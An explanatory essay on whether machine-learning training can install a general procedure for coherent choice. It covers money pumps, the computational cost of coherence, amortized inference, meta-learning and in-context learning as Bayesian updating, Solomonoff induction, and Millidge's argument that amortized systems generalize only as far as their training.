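# Can training teach a general procedure for coherent choice? Meta-learning, in-context learning and novelty

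## Paying for coherent choice in advance

An agent chooses coherently when its preferences and probabilities fit together, so that no series of trades it would accept guarantees a loss. Many decision theorists treat coherence as a minimum standard of rationality. It requires that an agent's wants not work against each other, but leaves open what those wants are. Meeting the standard takes computation, often a great deal of it, and an agent that has to choose quickly cannot repeat all of it for every choice. With machine learning, the heavy computation can be done once, during training, and each later choice can draw on the result. This approach runs into difficulty in situations that training never covered. One response is to train the system in a procedure for reaching answers instead of in the answers themselves, but researchers disagree about how general such a procedure can be.

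### A money pump, and what it costs to avoid one

The usual illustration of incoherence is the money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets one in a university in 1955. A candidate has three possible contracts: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) and assistant professor at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, since each step up in prestige costs only a little salary, but prefers C to A, since the difference in pay between them is large. The candidate starts with A and pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

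A candidate who sees all the offers coming can escape this version by trading A for C and then refusing to trade further. Gustafsson replies by rearranging the offers. The dean first proposes that the candidate pay a small fee to keep A for certain. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B, and if the candidate refuses that too, a free choice between C and A. The candidate knows they would choose C at the last step, so they would accept B at the step before. They prefer A minus a small fee to B, so they pay the fee at the outset. A candidate with foresight therefore pays for A, which was available for free. Such arguments support expected utility theory, on which an agent ranks options by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability. Gustafsson finds money pumps for three of the theory's four axioms and something just short of one for the fourth, continuity.

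Probabilities can clash in the same way. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. They spend $1.20 on two tickets that together are certain to return $1. Betting theorists call this a Dutch book.

A cycle among three contracts is easy to spot, but with many choices the difficulty depends on the kind of consistency required. According to *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability* (2026), a 1982 method from the economist Hal Varian checks whether a list of purchases fits some utility function, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the list. Testing for a utility function that treats separate groups of goods separately is slightly stricter but much harder. That problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows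 a polynomial-time method and that one exists only if P = NP. Repairing an inconsistent record can be as hard. In *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, Boodaghians and Vetta (2015) studied how to make a record consistent by removing as few purchases as possible, and found the problem tractable with two goods and NP-complete with three.

Even checking whether probabilities are coherent is computationally hard. A set of $n$ yes-or-no propositions can be true or false in up to $2^n$ combinations, and coherent probabilities have to come from a single distribution over all of them. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) explains that checking for this is equivalent to a problem called probabilistic satisfiability. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives a short proof that this problem is NP-complete. A coherent set always has a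 small certificate that a computer can verify quickly, and if every probability is 1, the problem becomes ordinary logical satisfiability, which is already NP-complete. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* recounts a related example about people, which the philosopher Christopher Cherniak gave in 1986. A person has just 140 logically independent beliefs. The number of ways these could be true or false has 43 digits, and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to go through them all.

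NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical instances are easy. Still, no agent can check everything it believes and wants before each decision.

### Amortization

Accountants amortize a cost by spreading it over many years. Amortized computation spreads the cost of one long calculation over many later uses. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives the idea an exact form. Let $x$ be a situation, $y$ a possible response, and $f(y;x)$ the cost of giving that response in that situation. Solving afresh means finding, for each $x$ that turns up,

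$$y^{*}(x) \in \arg\min_{y} f(y;x).$$

Amortizing means choosing the parameters $\theta$ of a single function $\hat{y}_\theta$, usually a neural network, that maps situations to responses:

$$\arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)} \, f(\hat{y}_\theta(x);x).$$

Both formulas contain a search. Solving from scratch means searching over responses once $x$ has arrived, whereas training searches over parameters beforehand, after which each response takes one pass through the network. Amos gives an example with images of handwritten digits, in which a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds for a batch of 1,024 problems. Solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

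The term $p(x)$ is the distribution of training situations. Training lowers the average loss over those situations, weighted by how often each occurs, and nothing in the formula rewards good responses to situations that $p(x)$ leaves out.

A trained function can take quite different forms. Amos calls a model fully amortized if it maps $x$ to a response without consulting $f$ again. A semi-amortized model does consult $f$, typically in steps. It might begin from a learned starting point and move downhill a few times,

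$$\hat{y}^{t} = \hat{y}^{t-1} - \alpha \nabla_y f(\hat{y}^{t-1};x),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. This is close to the difference between a stored answer and a learned procedure. A stored answer is a learned link from a situation straight to a response. A learned procedure is a learned way of turning new evidence, or a new problem, into a response. A pupil who has memorised the multiplication table up to twelve has stored answers; a pupil who has learned long multiplication can work out 347 × 26 without ever having met it. In neural networks the line is less clean. A fully amortized network that reads in a whole dataset and returns probabilities for what produced it could be doing something of either sort inside, and its performance on familiar datasets would not settle which.

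### Reusing inferences

The idea has roots in the study of human reasoning. People recognise a word or an object within a few hundred milliseconds. Their perception often looks like the product of Bayesian inference, the revision of probabilities in the light of evidence, yet computers are slow even at approximating such inference. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) suggested that people may not solve these problems from scratch, because they have solved so many similar ones before.

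Their method used Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. Such a network normally runs from causes to observations. For example, the light falling on a surface and the surface's reflectance determine the brightness that reaches the eye. Perception has to work backward, inferring the light and the surface from the brightness. Stuhlmüller and colleagues estimated these backward probabilities one small step at a time, using samples left over from earlier inferences. They proved that backward steps learned from one set of observations hold for every other set, provided that the samples include the values on which a step depends. On a network of 120 variables, they trained on ten inference tasks and tested on a different one. With little training, large learned steps did worse than Gibbs sampling, a standard method that revises one variable at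 a time, but with more training they reached accurate answers sooner. The computer still had to correct the answers that the learned steps proposed, using an accept-or-reject test on the new problem, so some of the computation took place at the moment of decision.

Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested whether people reuse inferences like this. They told 146 subjects about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general at the top defects with probability 0.5. Any other officer defects with probability 0.7 if his superior defects and 0.3 if his superior stays loyal. The subjects then judged whether an officer would defect, given what some of the others had done.

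The sub-query was about a middle-ranking officer and gave the conduct of his two subordinates. The target, a harder question, was about the general and added the conduct of a second middle-ranking officer. The answer to the sub-query can be used to work out the target. For example, if everyone observed has defected, Bayes' rule gives the first officer a probability of about 0.84 of having defected. Someone who already has that number can use it to calculate the general's probability, which is about 0.80. Someone who reuses a wrong answer for the officer will get the general wrong in a predictable direction.

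Gershman and Goodman tested that prediction. Every subject answered the target question fifth, but 73 of them answered the sub-query third and the other 73 answered it sixth. The experimenters put each subject's answer to the sub-query into Bayes' rule and compared the result with the subject's answer to the target. The two correlated when the sub-query came before the target (r = 0.28) but not when it came after (r = −0.11, indistinguishable from zero). A control question with the same structure as the target, but with no sub-query of its own among the questions, showed no correlation in either order. In a second experiment, where subjects had to answer quickly, answering the sub-query first also made them faster on the target.

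A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in people's answers on the target. The order effect is stronger evidence because both groups answered the same questions. But the subjects reused only one intermediate result, inside one small network they had just seen. They used a stored answer flexibly, which falls well short of having a general method for drawing inferences.

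### When training pays for itself

Suppose, for illustration, that working out a decision from scratch takes 100 units of computation, while training takes 1,000,000 units and reduces each later decision to 1 unit. After $N$ decisions, working each one out from scratch has used $100N$ units, and the trained system has used $1{,}000{,}000 + N$. The totals are equal at $N = 1{,}000{,}000/99$, or about 10,101 decisions.

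If half the decisions are novel, and the system recognises them and solves them in full, every decision still uses 1 unit for the attempt and half use another 100, for an average of 51. The saving per decision falls from 99 units to 49, so training saves more than it used only after about 20,408 decisions. For a novel share $q$, the break-even point is $1{,}000{,}000/(99 - 100q)$ decisions, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches 0.99.

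A learned procedure might use 10 units per decision, ten times as many as looking up a stored answer, but it would also handle novel cases. If training it takes the same 1,000,000 units and each decision then takes 90 fewer units than it would without training, the procedure will have saved as much as its training used after $1{,}000{,}000/90$, or about 11,111 decisions, however many of them are novel.

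| Share of decisions that are novel | Break-even with stored answers | Break-even with a learned procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,101 | 11,111 |
| 10% | 11,236 | 11,111 |
| 50% | 20,408 | 11,111 |
| 90% | 111,111 | 11,111 |
| 99% or more | never | 11,111 |

The procedure does better once more than 9 percent of decisions are novel. But the right-hand column assumes that it works on novel cases, and the middle column assumes that the system can tell when a case is novel. A system that misses the novelty uses its 1 unit and gives a bad answer, a loss the table omits. People seem prone to the same failure. Dasgupta argues in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality* that many well-known human biases arise when people reuse earlier computations on a question unlike those they have met before.

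Statisticians face this trade-off in practice, and *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) recommends working out the break-even point before choosing a method. That point can come later than the speed of a trained network suggests. In a test in *From Mice to Trains* (2026), a network took about 39 minutes to train and then analysed 500 datasets in 0.92 seconds. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a sampling method that starts from scratch on each dataset, took 33 minutes for all 500. At those rates, the network would have to analyse roughly 590 datasets before it saved time overall.

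*Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) describes a system much like the one in the middle column. It measures how far each new dataset lies from the training data, accepts the network's answer if the distance is small, tries a quick correction if it is not, and falls back on MCMC if the correction fails. One test deliberately used 1,000 datasets drawn from a wider range than the network had trained on. The system accepted the network's answer for 523, corrected it for 357 and used MCMC to solve 87, leaving 33 without an acceptable answer. This took 15 minutes, compared with an estimated 85 for using MCMC on every dataset. In another problem, where the test datasets came from the same distribution as the training data, the system saved far more time, taking 5 minutes instead of 688 for 10,000 datasets. In a third problem, with 15,000 datasets from a psychological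 test, MCMC on the 675 hardest took 526 of the 659 minutes. A procedure that could handle such cases without MCMC is attractive because a few percent of the datasets can take up most of the computing time.

### Storing a way of learning

Meta-learning means training a system on many tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting how objects move on different planets. Only the strength of gravity differs between planets, so a system that has learned the laws of motion on several of them needs to estimate just that one number on the next. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a well-known method, learns a set of initial network weights from which a little ordinary training on a new task produces a good model. MAML still adjusts those weights by gradient descent, a rule that people designed.

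In-context learning means adapting to a task from examples in the input without changing the network's weights. Large language models do this when a prompt contains a few worked cases followed by a new one. The weights store a way of using examples to make a prediction, but what the model learns from the examples is lost when the input is removed. Mittal and colleagues note that the approach works poorly with large datasets because everything about the new task has to fit into the input.

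A learned optimizer is a trained network that stores the rule for adjusting a model's weights. Ordinary training instead uses a hand-written formula, such as Adam. At each step, the learned optimizer takes in the gradients, which show how the error would respond to small changes in the weights, and outputs the change to make. The model being trained can be a standard one.

A learned optimizer is clearly a procedure, since it runs step by step and does nothing except update. In-context learning is less clear. Mittal and colleagues point out that a single network both adapts to the examples and makes the prediction, and that it is hard to tell which internal activity belongs to which task. One question is therefore whether training can store a procedure at all, or only enough answers to imitate a procedure on familiar tasks. Another is whether a stored procedure works on cases that training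 did not cover. The AI researcher Beren Millidge sees this kind of novelty as the weak point of amortized systems, and an agent without a procedure that handles it would have to search for its answer at decision time.

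## The case that training can install a general procedure

The most optimistic view comes from a group of researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, that includes Pedro Ortega, Tim Genewein, Jordi Grau-Moya and Marcus Hutter. They argue that training can store a real procedure, that this procedure amounts to Bayesian updating, and that it can be as broad as the training tasks, which in principle could include every pattern a computer can generate. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets out the argument and concludes that a slow learner with enough data and computation can acquire "an entire reasoning procedure". *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) updates the argument and applies it to large language models.

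The argument begins with a network that predicts sequences. It receives one symbol at a time and, before each one, outputs a probability for every possible next symbol. As in all in-context learning, the trained network keeps what it learns about a new sequence in its memory, such as a recurrent network's internal state or a language model's context window.

### Why log-loss leads to Bayes' rule

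In each round of training, the computer draws a task $\theta$ with probability $P(\theta)$ and then a sequence $x = x_1, \dots, x_T$ from that task. The network never receives $\theta$. The computer adjusts the network's weights to reduce the log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the symbol that came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of two.

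Let $\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ be the network's forecast for a symbol given all the earlier ones. Multiplying the forecasts along a sequence gives a probability $\pi(x)$ for the whole sequence, so the log-losses add up to $-\log \pi(x)$. The average loss over tasks and sequences is

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta) \sum_x P(x \mid \theta)\,[-\log \pi(x)] = -\sum_x P(x) \log \pi(x), \qquad P(x) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta).$$

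The right-hand side no longer mentions individual tasks. It depends only on $P(x)$, the overall probability that a sequence turns up in training. This is the Bayesian mixture, an average over the possible tasks weighted by how often each occurs. The loss then splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x P(x) \log \pi(x) = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \pi).$$

The entropy $H(P)$ measures how unpredictable the training data are and does not depend on the network. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the network's distribution is from the mixture. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so only the mixture achieves the lowest possible loss.

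A mixture may sound like a fixed average, but its forecasts adapt to the sequence so far:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t}), \qquad P(\theta \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x_{<t} \mid \theta).$$

The second formula is Bayes' rule. Tasks that made the observed symbols likely gain weight, and the others lose it.

The training data already reflect this rule, so nobody has to program it into the network. Suppose training uses 20,000 sequences of coin tosses, half from a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time and half from one that lands heads 10 percent of the time. About 729 sequences from the heads-heavy coin begin with three heads and then a tail, compared with about 9 from the other coin. This ratio of 81 to 1 matches the odds that Bayes' rule gives in favor of the heads-heavy coin after that opening. The next toss is heads in about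 657 of these 738 sequences, so a network that learns this frequency will forecast heads with a probability of 0.89. Ortega and colleagues call such data Bayes-filtered. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) still uses the term and formally defines a transformer trained in this way.

The extra loss the mixture incurs by covering many tasks also appears small. Since $P(x)$ is at least $P(\theta)P(x \mid \theta)$ for any task $\theta$, the mixture's total log-loss can exceed that of a predictor that knew the task from the start by at most $\log_2 (1/P(\theta))$ bits. With 1,000 equally likely tasks, this limit is about 10 bits over the whole sequence, however long it is. With a million tasks, it rises only to about 20 bits.

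### A coin and the wrong prior

Now suppose that training draws the bias of each coin uniformly between 0 and 1. The mixture then has a simple rule. After $t$ tosses, of which $n_H$ were heads, it forecasts heads with probability

$$\frac{n_H + 1}{t + 2}.$$

Three heads and one tail give 4/6, or 2/3.

Suppose the trained network is then used where half the coins have a bias of 0.1 and half a bias of 0.9. After three heads and one tail, the right forecast is about 0.89, as in the earlier example, but the network still gives 2/3. Its forecasts are coherent because they match those of a perfect Bayesian reasoner with a uniform prior, so no set of bets at its prices would guarantee a loss. But that prior is wrong for these coins, and an agent that relied on the forecasts would accept 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next toss is heads. The ticket is worth 89 cents, so the agent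 would lose 19 cents on average.

The error shrinks with more tosses, because a uniform prior gives some weight to biases near 0.9. After 36 heads in 40 tosses, the forecast is 37/42, or 0.88. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured the total added loss from a similar mismatch. They trained one small transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then tested both on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For exact Bayesian predictors, the difference is 2.290 bits. The transformers had evidently learned the priors as well as how to update them. The total difference is small, but the early error still matters to an agent that must decide after four tosses.

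### From forecasts to actions

Ortega and colleagues describe two ways to turn a predictor into an agent. A bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts, illustrates both.

One way is to train the network to predict an expert's choices. Each training task comes with an expert who knows the payouts and indicates the best action. The network's input doesn't identify the task, so its best forecast averages the experts' choices, weighted by the probability of each task given the evidence so far. The agent draws its action from this forecast, so if there is a 70 percent chance that the left machine is better, it plays left with probability 0.7. This strategy is called Thompson sampling, after the statistician who proposed it in 1933.

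The agent must not treat its own actions as evidence about the task, but training on recordings of experts can teach it to do so. Suppose the experts knew which of two doors hid a prize and always walked to the correct one. In the recordings, walking to the left door is a sure sign that the prize is on the left. An agent trained on them might walk left by chance and then confidently predict that the prize is there. Genewein and colleagues call this a causal delusion and regard it as a serious obstacle to turning sequence predictors into agents. To avoid this delusion, the agent chooses the actions during training, and the expert only marks what the right choice would have been.

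The other way uses rewards in place of experts. The network estimates the value of each action, meaning the total future reward to expect after taking it, given everything observed so far. Training moves each estimate $q_t(a_t)$ towards

$$r_t + q_{t+1}(a_{t+1}),$$

the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next action. The agent begins by acting almost at random and gradually favors the actions with higher estimates. If training succeeds, it ends up choosing whatever maximizes expected total reward under the mixture, which makes it Bayes-optimal. This takes account of the value of information: trying an unfamiliar machine is worth more with a hundred plays left than with one. On the last play nothing remains to be learned, yet a Thompson sampler may still pick the machine with the lower expected payout. A Bayes-optimal agent will not. Ortega and colleagues consider Bayes-optimal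 behavior far harder to learn, partly because nobody can supply the right actions in advance.

### How much coherence a sequence predictor has

In the ideal case, this training produces a coherent agent. The mixture is one joint distribution over whole sequences, so its forecasts at different times fit together. After three heads and one tail, the forecast for heads is 2/3. Another head would raise it to 5/7 and a tail would lower it to 4/7. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is

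$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{5}{7} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{4}{7} = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

so the agent does not expect its opinion to drift in either direction. An agent that maximizes expected utility under this distribution also meets the standard that money-pump arguments support.

However, much of this coherence comes from the form of the output. Ortega and colleagues point out that fixing a forecast for every possible past determines a unique distribution over sequences. Even the nonsensical forecasts of a network with random weights multiply together into one joint distribution, and conditioning on it gives the same forecasts back. Training makes the distribution match the tasks, and it also has to teach the network that the order of coin tosses does not matter. Large language models do not fully respect this kind of regularity. Genewein and colleagues cite a study by Falck and others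 that checked whether the models' forecasts avoid predictable drift on data whose order is irrelevant, and found systematic violations. Genewein and colleagues attribute these to the gap between a real network and the ideal one.

The coherence is also thin because it applies to strings of symbols, regardless of what they mean. "Will it rain tomorrow?" and "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" are different strings, and a distribution over text can put a probability of 0.6 on "yes" after each. Both forecasts might be accurate, because the wording is evidence about who is writing and where. People in wet places may ask about rain more often, while people planning picnics may ask whether it will stay dry. But an agent that used both numbers as its own probabilities for tomorrow's weather would buy the two tickets described earlier and lose 20 cents for certain. The log-loss derivation does not require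 the two probabilities to add up to 1. If they do, it is because of patterns in the training data.

### Inside trained agents

The derivation covers what a network outputs but leaves open how the network computes it. For coin tosses, an efficient procedure need only count heads and tails. There are 2,047 possible histories of up to ten tosses but only 66 possible pairs of counts, so a counter is much more compact than a table of stored answers. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states. The states formed a grid closely resembling the grid of counts. For example, heads-tails and tails-heads, which have the same counts, led to nearly the same memory state.

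Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) made this comparison systematic in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks with known optimal solutions, using episodes of 20 steps. They compared the networks' forecasts with the optimal ones in the prediction tasks. In the bandit tasks they compared rewards, because several strategies can be equally good. Across ten training runs and 500 test episodes per task, the trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agents. The runs differed early in training and then converged on the same behavior.

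To compare the agents' internal workings, Mikulik and colleagues tested whether the trained and optimal agents could simulate each other. They trained a small network to translate one agent's memory states into the other's, then checked whether the translated states produced the right outputs. Translating from the trained agent to the optimal one worked very well. Translating in the other direction was less reliable, probably because the trained agents kept distinctions that the optimal agents discard. For example, an optimal agent has the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, so a translation can't recover the two separate states that a trained agent may have.

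This is good evidence that the trained networks stored the information a Bayesian reasoner needs. The similarity of the memory states is weaker evidence than the match in outputs, because untrained networks often scored about as well on that similarity. A random recurrent network tends to give every history its own state, so its states contain the information before training. The tasks were also simple, and test episodes came from the same distribution as training episodes.

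Later experiments used harder problems. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins whose bias changes at unannounced moments. Over 256 tosses, the networks' total loss was within about a hundredth of a nat (a nat is about 1.4 bits) of the exact Bayesian algorithm's, and they quickly revised their forecasts after each change. When the changes followed a different pattern from the one in training, the networks, like the exact algorithm, did worse than the best possible predictor.

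### Training on every program

If widening the range of tasks is cheap, the logical extreme is to train on every computable pattern. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described the ideal predictor for this case in 1964. Ortega and colleagues introduce the idea with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. Most people would continue with 5, but the formula $t^4 - 10t^3 + 35t^2 - 49t + 24$ fits the same four numbers and continues with 29. Solomonoff's method keeps both explanations and gives more weight to the simpler one, as measured by the length of the computer program that generates it. The probability that a sequence begins with $x$ is

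$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Here $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The sum covers every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight.

Solomonoff induction means predicting with $M$, which is Bayesian updating with every computable explanation in the prior. If a computable process generates the data, and the shortest program for that process is $K$ bits long, then the expected sum of the squared forecast errors over an endless sequence is at most $K \ln 2$. For a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 693. Because the total is finite over infinitely many forecasts, the errors must eventually shrink towards zero.

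No computer can calculate $M$, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which ones will run forever without producing anything more. But it is easy in principle to sample from $M$ by feeding random bits to the machine as a program and recording the output. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues used this method to generate training data in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). By the log-loss argument, a network that reached the lowest possible loss on enough such data would have amortized Solomonoff induction.

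To make sampling practical, the researchers limited each program's length, number of steps and output length. They proved that the resulting prior approaches $M$ as these limits rise. In the experiments, programs ran for up to 1,000 steps and produced up to 256 symbols. Most random programs generate dull output, so they also favored some combinations of instructions over others, which produced 137 times as many interesting programs. They proved that such weighting keeps the prior universal under mild conditions, chiefly that every program retains some chance of selection. The weighted prior is equivalent to Solomonoff's prior on a different universal machine. Long-run guarantees therefore still hold, but the choice of machine can matter a great deal for short sequences.

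The networks learned many of the patterns in this data, and larger ones did better. Grau-Moya and colleagues then tested whether the learning would transfer. Transformers trained only on the output of random programs showed a small gain in accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. LSTMs transferred best to variable-order Markov sources, in which the probability of each symbol depends on a varying number of preceding symbols. The baseline for those sources was easy to beat, because it guessed uniformly at random. The results suggest that networks can learn something reusable from random programs, but the results fall far short of universal prediction. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks share Solomonoff induction's universality.

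A stronger reason for doubt comes from testing networks on longer sequences than they were trained on. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks directly on variable-order Markov sources, for which an algorithm called context tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture. At the training length of 256 symbols, the largest transformer matched the algorithm so closely that their forecasts overlapped. At 1,024 symbols, the LSTMs got somewhat worse and the transformers failed badly, though the exact algorithm works at any length. Genewein and colleagues think the likely cause is how transformers represent position, since positions beyond 256 never occurred in training. Whatever the cause, the close match at the training length did not show that the transformer had learned the general algorithm.

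There is also an objection in principle. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Sterkenburg argued in 2018 that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties. Nor can any trained network predict every computable sequence. Suppose a program runs the network and always outputs whichever of two symbols the network gives the lower probability. This sequence is computable, but the network never gives the correct symbol a probability above one half. A defender can reply that the program has to contain the whole network, so it is enormously long and has a tiny weight in the prior, and that such sequences would hardly ever arise by chance. However, an opponent with a copy of the network could generate them deliberately to exploit it.

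### From random programs to language models

Genewein and colleagues argue that ordinary language-model training does something similar with better data. Books, code and mathematics come from a huge variety of processes, and unlike the output of random programs, they resemble the problems people care about. On this view, a language model is an amortized Bayesian predictor whose prior comes from human writing, and it approaches universal prediction as its training data become more diverse and the model gets larger.

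Their most striking evidence comes from data compression. A good predictor can also compress data, because likely symbols need fewer bits. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on text, compressed image data to 48.0 percent of its original size, compared with 61.7 percent for the image format PNG. It compressed speech to 21.0 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for the audio format FLAC. These figures exclude the model's own size, which would make it impractical as a compressor, but they show that it could find patterns in unfamiliar kinds of data. Scale seems to matter, since a text-trained transformer with 3.2 million parameters more than doubled the size of the image data. Genewein and colleagues do not know where between these sizes the ability appears, or how much it depends on the training data.

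They also point to chess as a case of amortized planning. Researchers trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to reproduce a chess engine's evaluations of positions from 10 million games. Without searching through future moves, it solved 95.4 percent of the chess puzzles in a test set, none of which had appeared in training. Its tournament rating was 2299, about 400 points below the engine's rating with 50 milliseconds per move. The network clearly did more than memorize positions, although every new position still came from the same game.

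### The assumptions behind the argument

The proof that training leads to the Bayesian mixture assumes that optimization succeeds, that the network can represent the mixture, and that the true task lies within the training range.

Real training uses limited data and may stop short of the lowest loss. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2026) study the effect of limited data on a simplified transformer. They divide its error into the gap between the network and the ideal Bayesian predictor, and the error from uncertainty about the task, which no predictor could avoid. Their upper bound on the gap falls as the number of training prompts grows, if the network is large enough. This result assumes that new tasks come from the same mixture as the training tasks. Li and Teng (2026) also prove, in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, that the average gap can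 be small even when errors on rare tasks are large.

Capacity matters most when the structure of a task is hard to find. In one of Feder and Urbanke's experiments, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of values that evolved independently. The table matching symbols to pairs changed with every sequence, so the network had to infer it from the symbols. After 1,024 symbols, transformers with two layers lost 0.13 to 0.14 bits per symbol relative to a predictor given the source. That was no better than the 0.124 bits lost by a Bayesian predictor that did not model the pairs. Transformers with eight layers and more training lost only 0.040 bits, close to the ideal Bayesian predictor's 0.038. Every sequence also had new transition probabilities drawn from a continuous range, so the network could not have succeeded by recalling a source from training.

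The assumption about the training range matters most for novelty. If an exact Bayesian predictor's prior contains only coins with heads probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, its forecast for a fair coin never settles at 0.5, however long the tossing continues. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.9 coin by nine, and each tail divides them by nine, so the forecast is 0.89 whenever heads are two ahead and 0.11 whenever tails are two ahead.

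Feder and Urbanke found the same kind of lasting error in a trained transformer. They trained it on symbols that stood for pairs of independently evolving values, this time with a fixed table, and then scrambled the symbols' labels for the test. They calculated that a Bayesian predictor with the old assumptions would keep losing 2.237 bits per symbol indefinitely. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer was losing 2.309, so it had learned Bayesian updating well enough to make nearly the same error as a Bayesian predictor with the wrong hypotheses.

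Networks can fail in less orderly ways. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that outside the training range, a network's forecasts may differ arbitrarily from those of the exact mixture, because the theory doesn't constrain them. They offer two explanations for why large language models still cope with many apparently new tasks. The training data may be so broad that few tasks are really new, or the architecture may favor solutions that happen to work beyond the data. They leave open which explanation is right.

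## The case that a learned procedure is only as broad as its training

On a more sceptical view, training can store a procedure, but the procedure will work only on the kinds of task that shaped it. This view builds on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, which Beren Millidge wrote in 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Millidge contrasts direct optimizers with amortized ones. A direct optimizer works out its response once a situation arises, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. An amortized optimizer uses a function it learned in training.

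The difference matters most in unfamiliar situations. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can find responses quite unlike any it has given before. Millidge writes that an amortized system's performance outside the training distribution depends "entirely" on how well its function approximator (the model, usually a neural network, that training fits to the examples) generalizes. Millidge thinks current networks almost certainly cannot generalize accurately to situations arbitrarily far from their training data, and suspects the same is true of function approximation in general.

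More computation would not remove this limit. With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best solution, whereas an amortized one only reaches the best possible estimate of how solutions are distributed in its data. Millidge gives the example of a language model asked to write a textbook from the year 2100. Its training data contain only present-day guesses about what such a book might contain, so a better model of the data would imitate those guesses better.

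One reader of the essay objected that unlimited computation could also generate unlimited training data, which might include the missing solutions. Another said Millidge had mistaken the way present networks happen to generalize for a limit on all learned functions. The second objection seems logically right. A pupil who learns long multiplication from a hundred examples may go on to get every product right, even though the pupil also relies entirely on generalization. Millidge shows that nothing guarantees breadth, but not how broad a given system is.

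### Procedures are fitted too

The argument also applies to a learned procedure, even though the procedure responds to new evidence instead of recalling an answer. A procedure is a function that takes in a history, meaning everything the system has received so far, and returns a response. Training fits this function by the same formula as any other amortized system, with histories in place of situations. The resulting updating rule is fitted to a sample of histories, and training does not reward good updating on histories outside that sample.

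Suppose that every training sequence consists of ten coin tosses. One function forecasts heads with probability $(n_H+1)/(t+2)$ after any number of tosses $t$, where $n_H$ is the number of heads so far. Another makes the same first ten forecasts and then forecasts 1/2 forever. The two have the same training loss, so if a network learns the first function, the reason must be its architecture or the way training searches through possible weights. Perhaps a plain counter is easier for a network to learn than a counter with a cutoff. The transformers that matched an exact Bayesian algorithm on 256 symbols and failed on 1,024 had evidently learned something more like the second function.

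The worry is about histories that were very unlikely in training, not every history that didn't appear there. There are about $10^{77}$ binary sequences of 256 symbols, so almost every full-length history is new, even when it comes from a training task, and networks often handle these well.

### An optimizer inside the network

Millidge concedes in a postscript that training might produce a direct optimizer inside the network. For some problems, the best way to predict solutions may be to search for them, and a network that learned to search would generalize better than we would expect from its training method. In 2022 Millidge thought a powerful internal optimizer unlikely, because a network's forward pass has a fixed length and cannot loop or branch as a tree search does. A reader replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer requires. Millidge also noted that a language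 model could get around this limit because it receives its own output as input, so a search could extend over many passes, especially if the model has a scratchpad. Models that reason in writing before they answer now routinely use this method.

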